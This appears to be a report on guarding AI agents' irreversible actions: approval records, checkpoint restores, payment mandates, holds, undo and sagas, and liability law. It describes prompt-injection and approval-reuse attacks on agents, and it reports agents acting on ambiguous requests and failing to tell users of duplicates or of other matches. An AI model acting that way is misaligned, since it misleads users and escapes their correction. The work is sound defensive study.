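CapLease keeps a lasting record of each approval outside the model. For Ana's room, it would work like this:

1. When Ana confirms, the system records the exact action, her confirmation and the number of permitted uses. If the agent asks for permission again on the strength of the same confirmation, it gets the existing record.
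2. Before sending the booking, the system checks that the approval is still valid, marks it as "prepared" and creates an idempotency key. It does this in one database operation, so if two agents try at once, only one succeeds.
3. The system sends the booking with the key, and uses the same key for any retry.
4. When the hotel returns a receipt with that key, the system marks the approval as "committed".

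Ana can withdraw her approval until step 2. After that, the hotel may already have acted, so the system continues with the existing key to find out whether it has. Similarly, once the approval expires, the system can't start the action, but it can safely retry one it has already started while the hotel still has a record of the key.

The approach depends on a service that recognises keys. In 12,000 tests, Xu and colleagues interrupted the system at 12 points, and it created no duplicates with such a service. When the service ignored keys, an interruption after the action but before the receipt led to a duplicate.

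A second version, which kept the same records on a server and sent the agent only a reference to them, performed equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record rather than the form of the permit. Xu and colleagues built and tested both versions in simulations, and the zeros mostly follow from the rules that the software enforces. They show that the software worked as designed, but are weaker evidence of how it would work with hotels or banks that have unfamiliar interfaces.

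Blocking a call can leave the task unfinished. In a test with 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed nine. They completed 37 when the system gave a structured explanation of each refusal, and 55 when they also used it to revise their plan. If the harness blocks a €265 booking, it should tell the agent that the price exceeds the approved amount, so the agent can look for a cheaper room or ask Ana.

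### When a session goes back in time

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which let a user or the software return the agent to an earlier state after a crash or a mistake. This restores the agent's memory but doesn't cancel a hotel room or reverse a payment. If the checkpoint was saved before Ana's booking, the restored agent has no record of the booking and may make it again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that detected duplicates by reference number. All ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a second payment, because the restored agent made up a new reference number and the bank treated the transfer as new. Ten trials without a restore produced no second payments. The experiment is small and covers one model, but it isolates the cause well. The researchers also looked at 12 agent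 frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call took effect exactly once.

Language models may word a request differently each time, even with settings meant to make their output consistent, so developers can't rely on a restored agent to reproduce the original call. Saving a key in the harness solves this only if the key is still there after the restore. If the harness saves it as part of the session, returning to an earlier checkpoint erases it.

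An approval can also be reused. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, then deletes the data. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and directs it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the simulated service checked only that it was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it also kept a list of used approvals. Tying the approval to the first customer would also have prevented this particular misuse.

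Restoring a server's records from a backup can bring back approvals that were already used. Zheng and colleagues cite a report about Vault, a program for storing passwords and other secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a backup. A company that restores its approval database should therefore cancel any approvals that might already have been used and ask people again.

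ACRFence, a proposed safeguard, would log every irreversible call and check calls made after a restore against that log. If Ana's agent requested the same room again, ACRFence would return the original result without contacting the hotel. If the agent requested a different hotel, ACRFence would block the call, show the earlier booking and require an explicit decision to start a new branch of work. Blocking the second booking permanently would be wrong because Ana might want both rooms.

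Zheng and colleagues want a language model to make the comparison, which would save developers from writing rules for each tool. They haven't built the system yet, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or be deceived. For payments, comparing stored fields such as the payee and amount seems safer, though it takes more work to set up.

### Limits on number and value

A user who wants to be asked less often can approve a group of actions in advance. Suppose Ana's employer lets an agent book up to five rooms for her team before the end of June, at no more than €250 each and €1,000 in total. A manipulated agent could still waste up to €1,000 within these limits, so the employer should set the total at an amount it could bear to lose rather than the most it expects to need.

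The software has to reserve money before it sends a request. Otherwise two agents working at the same time can both see €240 left and spend it. Timeouts cause a similar problem. Suppose the team has spent €760 and a request for a €240 room times out. If the software returns the €240 to the budget, the agent may book another room, and if the first request then takes effect, the total comes to €1,240. The software should keep the €240 reserved until there is proof that the first booking failed.

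Schrock (2026) similarly argues in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed permit can specify a budget but can't enforce it across several copies of a system, or show whether an earlier payment with an unknown outcome has used some of it. His proposal is an experimental draft from one company, not an internet standard.

Limits on how many actions an agent can take matter most for messages, which have no price. An agent allowed to send 12 dinner invitations shouldn't be able to send 46, but it could still send the 12 to the wrong people. The limit therefore works best with a list of permitted recipients.

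### How agent payment schemes record permission

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records permission in two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the payee, amount and payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

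If Ana is present, the hotel first signs the final offer. The agent drafts both mandates, and Ana views and signs them on a separate screen that doesn't use a language model. A hash of the hotel's offer ties the mandates together. If the price rises to €265, the hotel has to create a new offer with a different hash, so Ana's signature no longer matches and the hotel must refuse to complete the sale.

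If Ana is away, she can sign "open" mandates in advance, which set limits instead of naming one purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists limits on the seller, the items, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the number and frequency of payments, and the payment date. The open mandates also specify the agent's digital key. When the agent finds a suitable room, it uses this key to sign "closed" mandates for that purchase, and the seller and payment companies check them against her limits. A seller that can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits can require her to return and approve it.

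These limits suit a purchase of shoes better than a hotel booking, because the date limit covers when the payment takes place, not when Ana stays. The item's identifier would have to specify the nights of 4 and 5 June, or the seller and payment companies would need to agree on a new kind of limit. Mandates can also have an expiry time. AP2 recommends making it as short as the task allows, and the mandates in its examples last an hour.

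AP2 provides weaker protection against repeated purchases than against changed details. An agent could use one open mandate to sign for two rooms, each within the mandate's limits. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. The agent's provider has to enforce this in ordinary code, because a manipulated model might not follow this rule. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. If the provider's code fails, both purchases will have valid signatures. A shared record of used mandates at the payment company would be more reliable, and whoever checks a total budget needs to keep such a record anyway.

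Mastercard has developed a related system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduces it as a way to know that an agent is doing what the user asked "and nothing more". Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 sets out how users express permission and pass it on, while Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that banks and sellers can check. Verifiable Intent links the permission to the user's digital key and shows each company only the parts it needs. In a dispute, such records can show what the user signed, although who has to pay depends on the law.

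### When the approved description is false

All these measures check an action against an approval, so they can't detect when the approval was based on a false description. If the prompt shows "Hotel Aurora, €240" but the stored account number belongs to someone else, the harness will still pay that account because the action matches the approval.

Xu and colleagues measured how much their system depends on accurate information. With accurate descriptions, it allowed no unsafe actions in 9,584 test cases. It allowed them in 97.1 per cent of cases when the researchers labelled tools that change things as read-only, and in 94.1 per cent when they marked outside text as coming from the user. Leaving out the organisation's policy led to unsafe actions in only 1.5 per cent of cases. A digital signature would not have helped, because it proves only that nobody altered a description after signing,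 even if the description was false.

AP2's designers consider prompt injection infeasible to prevent, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker and require ordinary code to display the mandates. But the agent still drafts the mandates, and one sample request in the documentation sends the text for Ana's screen separately from the payment data she signs. Her wallet app therefore has to check that the two match. Otherwise, she might see €240 on the screen and sign for a larger amount.

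Honest mistakes can have the same result. The documentation defines the limit on each payment in cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the screen and the payment company used different units for the limit, Ana could approve €240 and authorise €24,000.

A harness can reduce these risks by taking the price and terms from the hotel's signed offer and checking the account number against an independent source. But planted text may also have steered the agent towards the Hotel Aurora even though a better room cost €180. These checks would not detect that, because every detail on Ana's screen would be accurate and the system would book the room she approved.

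## When can a hold, a delay or an undo replace the question?

If Ana's €240 room had come with free cancellation, she could have cancelled it the next day after hearing about a better one for €180. Time to reverse a booking gives her a second chance to catch a mistake, and she may know more by then. It might also let the agent act without asking. Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued for something like this in *GoEX* (2024), an early design for software that runs agents' actions. They reasoned that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a proposal in advance, so an agent could act first as long as the user could undo the action or the software had limited the possible damage.

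### Ways to keep an action reversible

Several common devices give the user more time, but they differ in what happens if the user does nothing.

| Action | Device | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Draft | The message stays unsent |
| Sending a message | Delayed sending | The message goes out when the delay ends |
| Booking a flight | Fare hold | The airline releases the seat |
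| Booking a flight or room | Free cancellation | The booking becomes binding |
| Paying by card | Authorise now, capture later | The seller takes the money, or the authorisation expires |
| Deleting a record | Soft deletion | The system erases the record after a set period |

Delayed sending, free cancellation and soft deletion can replace the question, because the action goes ahead without a reply and the user can still stop or reverse it. A draft or a fare hold only postpones the question, because it still needs the user's consent.

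Gmail can delay a message for up to 30 seconds after the user clicks "Send". That is enough time to cancel if the user spots a wrong name as they click, but it is too short if their agent is sending emails while they are in a meeting. A harness could hold an agent's routine messages for 15 minutes and notify the user when the hold begins. The right delay depends on the message, since a message saying dinner has moved to 8 is too late if it arrives at 7:55.

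A fare hold may guarantee the seat, the price or both for a limited time before the customer pays, so the agent has to check which. Part 259 of the US Department of Transportation's regulations requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or to let the customer cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours after the customer makes it. The rule applies only if the customer books a week or more before departure.

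The airline chooses whether to offer a hold or free cancellation. If it offers a hold, a customer who pays at once may have no right to cancel for free, so an agent that relies on the rule must know the airline's policy before it buys. The rule applies to airlines, so a travel site that sells the same ticket may have stricter terms. If an airline offers free cancellation and an agent books directly with it at 10:00 on Monday for a flight from Boston three weeks later, the traveller has until 10:00 on Tuesday to cancel. The rule does not protect someone changing to a later flight on the same day.

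Card payments have two stages. The bank sets the money aside when the seller authorises the payment, and the money moves when the seller captures it. A hotel could authorise £95 on Ana's card on Monday and plan to capture it on Wednesday. If she cancels on Tuesday, the hotel can release the money without a charge or a refund. She can't spend the £95 while it is on hold. The seller controls both stages, so an agent can't create this delay, but it can prefer sellers that offer one.

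Soft deletion hides a record but keeps it for a while. Google Drive, for example, keeps deleted files in its bin for 30 days. This protects the user only if the agent can't empty the bin on its own, so the harness should block permanent deletion or require confirmation for it. Soft deletion is the wrong choice when the user wants the data gone, as with a scan of someone else's passport.

### Sagas and the order of steps

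A trip usually involves several companies, and no single operation can make or cancel all the bookings at once. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for such cases, called a saga. It divides a long piece of work into steps that take effect separately, and pairs each step with a compensation, an action that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

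Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The system books the outbound flight (T1), a Berlin hotel (T2), a train (T3), a Cologne hotel (T4) and the return flight (T5). Each booking has a matching cancellation, C1 to C5. If the return flight is unavailable, the sequence is

T1, T2, T3, T4, T5 fails, C4, C3, C2, C1

The system then plans the affected part of the trip again. These cancellations follow each company's rules, so they may cost money. If the airline charges $200 to cancel the outbound flight and the railway keeps $20, the traveller pays $220 for a trip that never happens. If the airline offered free holds, holding both flights before buying anything would have revealed the problem at no charge. Cancelling everything may also be the wrong response, since the traveller might prefer to fly home from Frankfurt.

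In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested their system on planning problems, not live bookings. In one problem, a delayed flight disrupted a family's Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7's revised plan broke four of the stated conditions, including one against leaving the oven unattended. That failure is a good reason to store a trip's conditions outside the model, but the tests aren't evidence that compensation works with real airlines and hotels.

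The traveller in the first example wanted to exchange a morning flight for the 16:10 that day. The hardest step to offset is giving up the old seat, because somebody else may take it. The agent should therefore leave that step until the new seat is secure:

1. Get a quote for cancelling the morning flight. The refund is £90.80.
2. Hold a seat on the 16:10 at £140.
3. Ask the traveller to confirm the exchange, at a net cost of £49.20.
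4. Buy the held seat and check that the airline has issued the ticket.
5. Cancel the morning flight.
6. Email the colleague.

If the airline refuses the hold or the purchase, the traveller still has the morning flight. If the cancellation fails, the traveller has seats on both flights, and the agent can keep trying until the airline's deadline for cancelling the morning flight. The most the traveller can lose at that point is the £90.80 refund. The agent sends the email last so that the colleague doesn't hear about a flight the traveller never gets.

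Some agents in Liu and colleagues' tests cancelled before looking for a replacement. If this agent did the same and the 16:10 sold out, the next seat might cost £310. The change would then cost £219.20 instead of £49.20, or the traveller might not get there at all. With a 5 per cent chance of losing the seat, cancelling first adds £8.50 to the average cost and gains the traveller nothing. If the agent buys first, the cancellation might fail, but a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure adds only about 91 pence to the average cost.

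If the fare can't be held, the agent should check whether the airline can exchange the ticket in a single operation, which avoids a gap between the two bookings. If it can't, the agent can buy the new seat before cancelling the old one, and the prompt should state the worst case, which is that the traveller pays £140 and gets no refund. Some airlines cancel overlapping bookings in the same name, so the agent should check the rules and keep the overlap short. If the old seat has to be cancelled first, for instance because the traveller's card can't cover both tickets, the agent should warn the traveller that they may end up with no flight, and wait for a yes.

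### Withholding an effect or offsetting it

A saga can cancel a hotel room but can't unsend an email announcing the trip. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates effects that the software can offset from those it has to withhold. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then tries to send a confirmation email. The reservations go through immediately, and the agent receives the companies' real replies. The software holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued.

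The software sends the email once the agent has finished and no earlier work on the same bookings is outstanding. If the flight reservation fails, the software cancels the other reservations and discards the email, so nobody receives a false confirmation.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with emails that should not have gone out because a tool had failed, a request had timed out or something else had invalidated the work. They tried each method on 500 such cases.

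| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone, as in a saga | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none. One was try-confirm-cancel, in which a service reserves something and later confirms or releases it, much like a fare hold. In a separate test, every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix wasn't just blocking every email. But its protection depended on someone having classified the email correctly.

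Withholding an email until the work is complete doesn't ensure that the email is right. If the agent books the wrong hotel and no step fails, Atomix will still send the confirmation. Mohammadi and colleagues leave checks of meaning to a separate step just before release, which would be a natural place to ask the user. The method also can't help when the agent needs a reply to continue, as when it emails a hotel to ask whether Ana can check in at midnight.

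If software holds back two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email, it still has to release one before the other, and the second may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that software above the tools can't prevent this, because ordinary mail servers and web services offer no way to commit both together. The software can only keep trying for a limited time and then report which action went through.

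*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea by checking the whole task before anything becomes permanent. The agent edits a private copy of the files, and messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. The software records which results each action draws on, so it can detect, for example, when a message summarizes a log that contained a password. It then checks the edits and outward actions together and either releases or discards them all.

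The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks that led to a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the action went through in all 45. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it might do less well against others. It also can't withdraw a message after release. When a simulated user approved every risky action, the 45 tasks produced 45 requests for approval. Cordon still asked the question, but at a point where the software could show the complete effect.

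Undoing a deletion or an edit takes preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes an entire database, after which the information needed to reverse the deletion is gone. Each reversible tool in *CoAgent* therefore has separate parts to save what an undo would need, perform the action and reverse it. The undo is available only until the agent's work becomes final, when the software discards the saved copy. Tools that send external mail or make payments have no reversing part, and the software does not run them until agents with earlier claims have finished.

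An agent needs to be able to check and repair its changes as well as log them. Sah and colleagues tested a method that logged each change but couldn't reverse changes or check the remote service. After a lost reply, it recovered 43.9 per cent of the tasks that the agents could otherwise complete, compared with 42.8 per cent for plain retries. Even checking the service often failed when a fault interrupted a change halfway. In one task, a leftover lock file blocked the next attempt, and in another the service's records didn't show a partly uploaded file.

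*UndoBench* doesn't measure how well agents undo their actions. Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison and didn't test what happens when a compensation fails. Such tests seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### Does an undo make asking unnecessary?

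Agents may treat being able to undo an action as a reason to take it. When Zhao and colleagues made the action in their ambiguous requests reversible, several agents that had held back from the irreversible version acted much more often. The increase was 21 to 44 percentage points for four agents when the request named one clear record and then an ambiguous one, and 29 to 38 points for three agents when the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match.

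Acting on an ambiguous request could be reasonable if the agent then told the user about the other reservation, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted did so at most half the time. An undo is of little use to Sophia Silva if she doesn't know that the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63 per cent of the runs in which it had acted irreversibly, but by then it was too late to undo the action.

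These were earlier models, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test the newest, more cautious ones with a reversible action. But the agents in Li's experiment also usually failed to report problems, in that case their duplicates.

The $900 ticket from the worked example shows how much depends on whether the user finds out. Suppose again that 2 per cent of purchases are wrong, and that the airline refunds the ticket for $25 if the user cancels within a day. The earlier calculation put the possible loss at about $25, which assumes that somebody notices the mistake that day. If d is the chance that they do, the average loss from buying without asking is

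0.02 × (d × 25 + (1 − d) × 900)

If half of the notices reach the user in time, and the user catches 60 per cent of the errors in those, d is 0.3. The table compares this with other approaches, again assuming that a question costs $0.50 and catches 60 per cent of errors.

| Approach | Average cost per purchase |
|---|---|
| No question and no undo | $18.00 |
| Undo, with half of notices arriving in time (d = 0.3) | $12.75 |
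| Question, no undo | $7.70 |
| Undo, with every notice arriving in time (d = 0.6) | $7.50 |
| Question and undo, with half of the remaining errors noticed in time | $4.20 |

With these numbers, an undo can replace the question if the notice reliably arrives, but it is much worse than asking if the notice often doesn't. The harness's automatic notice should include the deadline and a button that reverses the action. If the undo window will close while the user is asleep or on a plane, the harness should ask before acting. A longer window helps because the user may discover the error without the notice, for example when a friend points out that the flight clashes with a wedding.

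An undo can also cost more than it saves. Even with perfect notices, it saves about $10 per purchase here, so an agent shouldn't pay $40 extra for a refundable fare just to guard against its own mistakes. The traveller may want the flexible fare for other reasons, such as a meeting that could move.

Acting without asking is best suited to frequent, low-stakes actions that can be undone completely and for free, such as moving a file to the bin or adding a private calendar entry. Booking a refundable room would also qualify, provided the agent tells Ana well before the cancellation deadline. For expensive bookings, a question and an undo work well together because each can catch errors that the other misses.

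### What an undo leaves behind

Even a successful cancellation may leave the user with a fee. Fees that are small compared with the price can add up to a large bill if an agent books and cancels repeatedly, so the user should know about them before approving the first booking. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy permitting an action should also permit a compensating action, such as a cancellation, if the conditions for the original action later cease to hold. That makes recovery faster, but approving a $900 flight could then also authorise a $200 cancellation fee. The harness should either disclose this in the prompt or ask again before paying the fee.

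Undoing a booking can't bring back what the agent gave up to make it, such as a seat on a morning flight. The agent should therefore check that the old option is still available before it cancels the new one. Otherwise, correcting a mistake could leave the traveller with no flight.

Holds and free cancellations can also harm other people. An agent could reserve five refundable rooms, let Ana choose one and cancel the rest the night before. She would pay nothing extra, but the hotels might have turned other guests away. If many agents did this, hotels would have good reason to shorten their free-cancellation periods or charge for holds. Limiting an agent to one provisional booking per stay would keep most of Ana's protection without tying up rooms she won't use.

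Once someone has read a message, a correction can change what they do next but can't undo what they have already done. Suppose the agent tells Ana's colleague that she will arrive at 18:00, and the colleague moves a client meeting and buys a new train ticket. Ten minutes later the agent cancels the flight and sends an apology. Ana gets a full refund, but the colleague still has the wrong ticket and has to call the client again. Other agents can also act on the first message, for instance by booking a restaurant for the new time, without the sending agent necessarily knowing. A message that others will act on should therefore wait until the booking is final, even if the booking is easy to cancel.

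## Who is bound when an agent books, cancels or sends by mistake?

In the United States and the European Union, the user usually has to pay for an agent's mistake if nobody can reverse it, because the law generally treats software as a tool of the person who uses it. The main exceptions depend on how the seller takes orders and how the user pays. Most of these rules were written before language models could be used to make purchases, and courts have yet to apply many of them to AI agents.

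### How software makes a contract in the United States

The basic American rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The key provision, as enacted in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, allows two automated programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person. The Act's official comments explain that the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine. Ana therefore can't get out of a hotel booking just by showing that she never saw it.

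Section 9 of the Act attributes a message to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes messages sent by the person's own software. Their example is a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. By the same reasoning, an email from Ana's agent accepting a landlord's offer would count as her acceptance. If the agent cancelled her hotel booking from her account, that would also count as her act, and the hotel wouldn't have to give the room back.

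The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they foresaw that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the Act accordingly. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind.

These provisions don't make every automated contract enforceable. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a mistake releases one of the parties.

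### Whose errors the American rule forgives

Section 10 of UETA sometimes lets an individual escape a mistaken order. Suppose Ana books on a hotel's automated website herself and types 10 rooms instead of one. If the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can avoid the booking. To do so, she must promptly tell the hotel that she didn't intend it, follow the hotel's reasonable instructions for returning anything she received, and not have used or benefited from the rooms. The hotel can't remove this right in its terms, but it can prevent the problem by showing a confirmation screen before the booking goes through.

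The rule doesn't help Ana if her own agent chooses the wrong night. It covers errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and the comments treat software errors separately. She might argue that the error was hers because her instruction was vague, but she gave it to her own agent, not the hotel's.

Another part of section 10 applies when both sides have agreed to use a security procedure that detects changes or errors. If only one side follows the procedure, and the other would have found the change or error by following it too, the side that followed it can avoid the mistaken record. A signed purchase mandate like the one described above might count as such a procedure. If the hotel had agreed to check the dates against Ana's mandate and failed to, she would have a better case. This is an inference from the wording of section 10, and courts have not tested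 it.

Otherwise Ana has to rely on the general law of mistake. American courts are reluctant to release a party from a contract because of its own mistake unless the other party knew or should have known of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A hotel has no reason to suspect a mistake when someone requests one room on an ordinary night, but it might if the request is for 40 rooms for one guest.

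### When the instruction was ambiguous

Zhao and colleagues quote the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of the law on human agents, such as travel agents and employees. Under that summary, an agent with unclear instructions who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act. A human assistant who found two reservations for Sophia Silva should therefore have asked which one to cancel. Zhao and colleagues' own standard allows an agent to act first and disclose the doubt while the action can still be undone, an option the quoted passage doesn't mention.

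The rule is difficult to apply to software because an AI agent isn't a legal person who can hold authority. If it is only a tool, its action is the user's action, however ambiguous the request was. Even with a human agent, a seller can often hold the customer to a purchase if the customer's own conduct made the agent appear to have authority. An airline that receives a valid cancellation through Sophia's account can't know that she meant the other flight. The rule on ambiguity may therefore be more useful as a measure of care in a dispute with the company that supplies the agent than as a defence against the airline.

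### Getting money back from an American bank or card company

Whether a booking binds the user is a separate question from whether the bank must refund the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that US law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised payments, typically to $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards and other electronic transfers if they report the problem in time. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, doesn't raise the limit for transfers from a bank account, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

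A customer who deliberately gives someone access to their account may lose protection against unauthorized transfers. Regulation E, which governs electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, does not treat a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it a card, code or other means of access. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the customer gave them. The customer is "fully liable" for that person's transfers until telling the bank that the person no longer has permission.

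The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. A court could treat the agent as Ana's tool, in which case she made the transfer herself. Or it could treat the company that runs the agent as the person she gave access to, in which case the rule about exceeding authority applies. Either way, she pays for the wrong room. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) similarly concludes that the law presumes a transfer is authorised once the consumer has provided credentials for the agent to use, even if the agent does something the consumer didn't intend.

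The answer is less clear if planted text caused the payment. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. But an attacker who misleads Ana's agent may never see her card number or password. A court could decide that the attacker initiated the transfer, or that the agent exceeded its authority. Until a court or the regulator settles this, Ana should disconnect a compromised agent and notify her bank immediately, because telling the bank can protect her against later transfers.

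Credit cards leave more room for a dispute. A payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This would help Ana if the hotel had no room when she arrived, but it would help less if the hotel had kept the room her agent booked.

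Many disputes may never reach a court. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that the private rules of payment networks will determine how companies classify and resolve agents' purchases long before courts or legislatures answer the legal questions. A user may therefore get a refund that the law doesn't require, or be refused one because the network accepts the agent's digital record as proof that the user gave permission.

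### Where European law requires a deliberate yes

EU law comes closer to requiring a confirmation. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges that an order creates a duty to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, the button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller doesn't comply, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

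The EU's Court of Justice applied this to a hotel booking in *Fuhrmann-2* in 2022. A guest had reserved four rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking" in German, then didn't turn up, and the hotel claimed €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page. It left the German court to decide whether people understand "booking" by itself to imply payment.

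It is unclear how the rule applies when an agent presses the button. A seller can argue that it displayed the right words and that the agent was the customer's tool. The customer can argue that the directive requires the consumer to acknowledge the duty to pay, and that no consumer read the label. If the agent books through an API, there may be no button, but the seller must still obtain an acknowledgement. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either situation. A cautious seller could require a record showing that the user personally accepted the price and the duty to pay.

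The E-Commerce Directive also requires online sellers to give customers a way to find and correct input errors before ordering. A page that summarises the dates and price would normally do this. An agent can read the summary, but if it has misunderstood which night Ana wants, it will find nothing to correct. The requirement doesn't cover contracts made entirely by email, so an agent that arranges a guesthouse booking that way doesn't have this safeguard.

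National law determines whether customers can cancel because of a mistake, as the directive gives them no general right to do so. Germany, for example, lets people rescind certain mistaken declarations if they act without undue delay, but they may have to compensate the other side for relying on the contract. It is uncertain whether an agent's wrong choice counts as such a mistake, because the agent may have booked the night it selected, but selected it for a reason that turned out to be wrong.

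### A right to withdraw that rarely covers travel

European consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent orders the wrong headphones, the user can usually send them back. Since 19 June 2026, sellers must also provide an online withdrawal function wherever this right applies. The customer fills in a withdrawal statement and then confirms it.

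The right to withdraw doesn't apply to hotel rooms, car rental, catering or leisure services booked for a specific date or period. Flights and train journeys are also largely outside the directive's withdrawal rules, although the rule on order buttons still applies to them. The exception protects businesses that may not be able to resell a room or seat if a customer withdraws shortly before the date. It also leaves people without the right for many of the bookings they would most like an agent to handle.

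The United Kingdom has kept similar rules on order buttons and withdrawal since leaving the EU. The United States gives buyers no general right to change their minds about an online purchase, though it has narrower rules such as the 24-hour one for flights described above.

### What the payment screen shows

EU payment law often requires another confirmation. When someone pays online, the bank normally has to verify their identity with two independent factors, such as a fingerprint and possession of a phone. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code becomes invalid if an agent changes either afterwards.

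This protects against a manipulated payment, but not necessarily against a wrong booking. If an agent books the wrong date for Ana, her banking app may correctly show "Hotel Aurora, €120" without showing the date. If she approves it, she has authorised the payment, even though she would have rejected the booking had she seen the date.

A customer may not see a payment screen, because banks can skip authentication for some small payments, for payees she has marked as trusted and for payments that appear low-risk. If she never consented to a payment, her bank must normally refund it, but she may lose that protection if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Giving an agent a password or passcode might count as gross negligence, depending on the circumstances and the bank's terms. An agent that sends the payment to her banking app and never handles her credentials would be safer.

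These rules are due to change. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) reported in July that the EU had reached provisional agreement on a new payment services directive and regulation. The British government plans to let its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, write new authentication rules. Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future-proof framework for payments* (2026) reports that the government also asked whether current concepts of authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments still suit AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and core consumer protections would remain in legislation, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026).

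Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the central question is when a payment exceeds the authority the payer gave the agent, whether because the model made something up or because it pursued its goal too far. Current British law wasn't written with that question in mind.

### Businesses that use agents to deal with customers

The law is clearer when a company's own software misleads a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, although a page linked in its answer ruled out applications after travel.

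Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers didn't have to check one part against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded him the C$650.88 difference plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

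Moffatt v. Air Canada is weaker authority for agents than its fame suggests. The chatbot gave information but took no action, and it worked for the airline rather than the customer. Moffatt won because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, so the decision doesn't establish that a company is liable for every error its software makes. The airline might also have had a contractual defence, but it didn't give the tribunal the relevant terms.

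The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It advises them to test agents before use and have a person regularly check the agents' decisions. If an agent handling refunds ignores the company's extended returns period, for instance, the company should quickly correct it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers.

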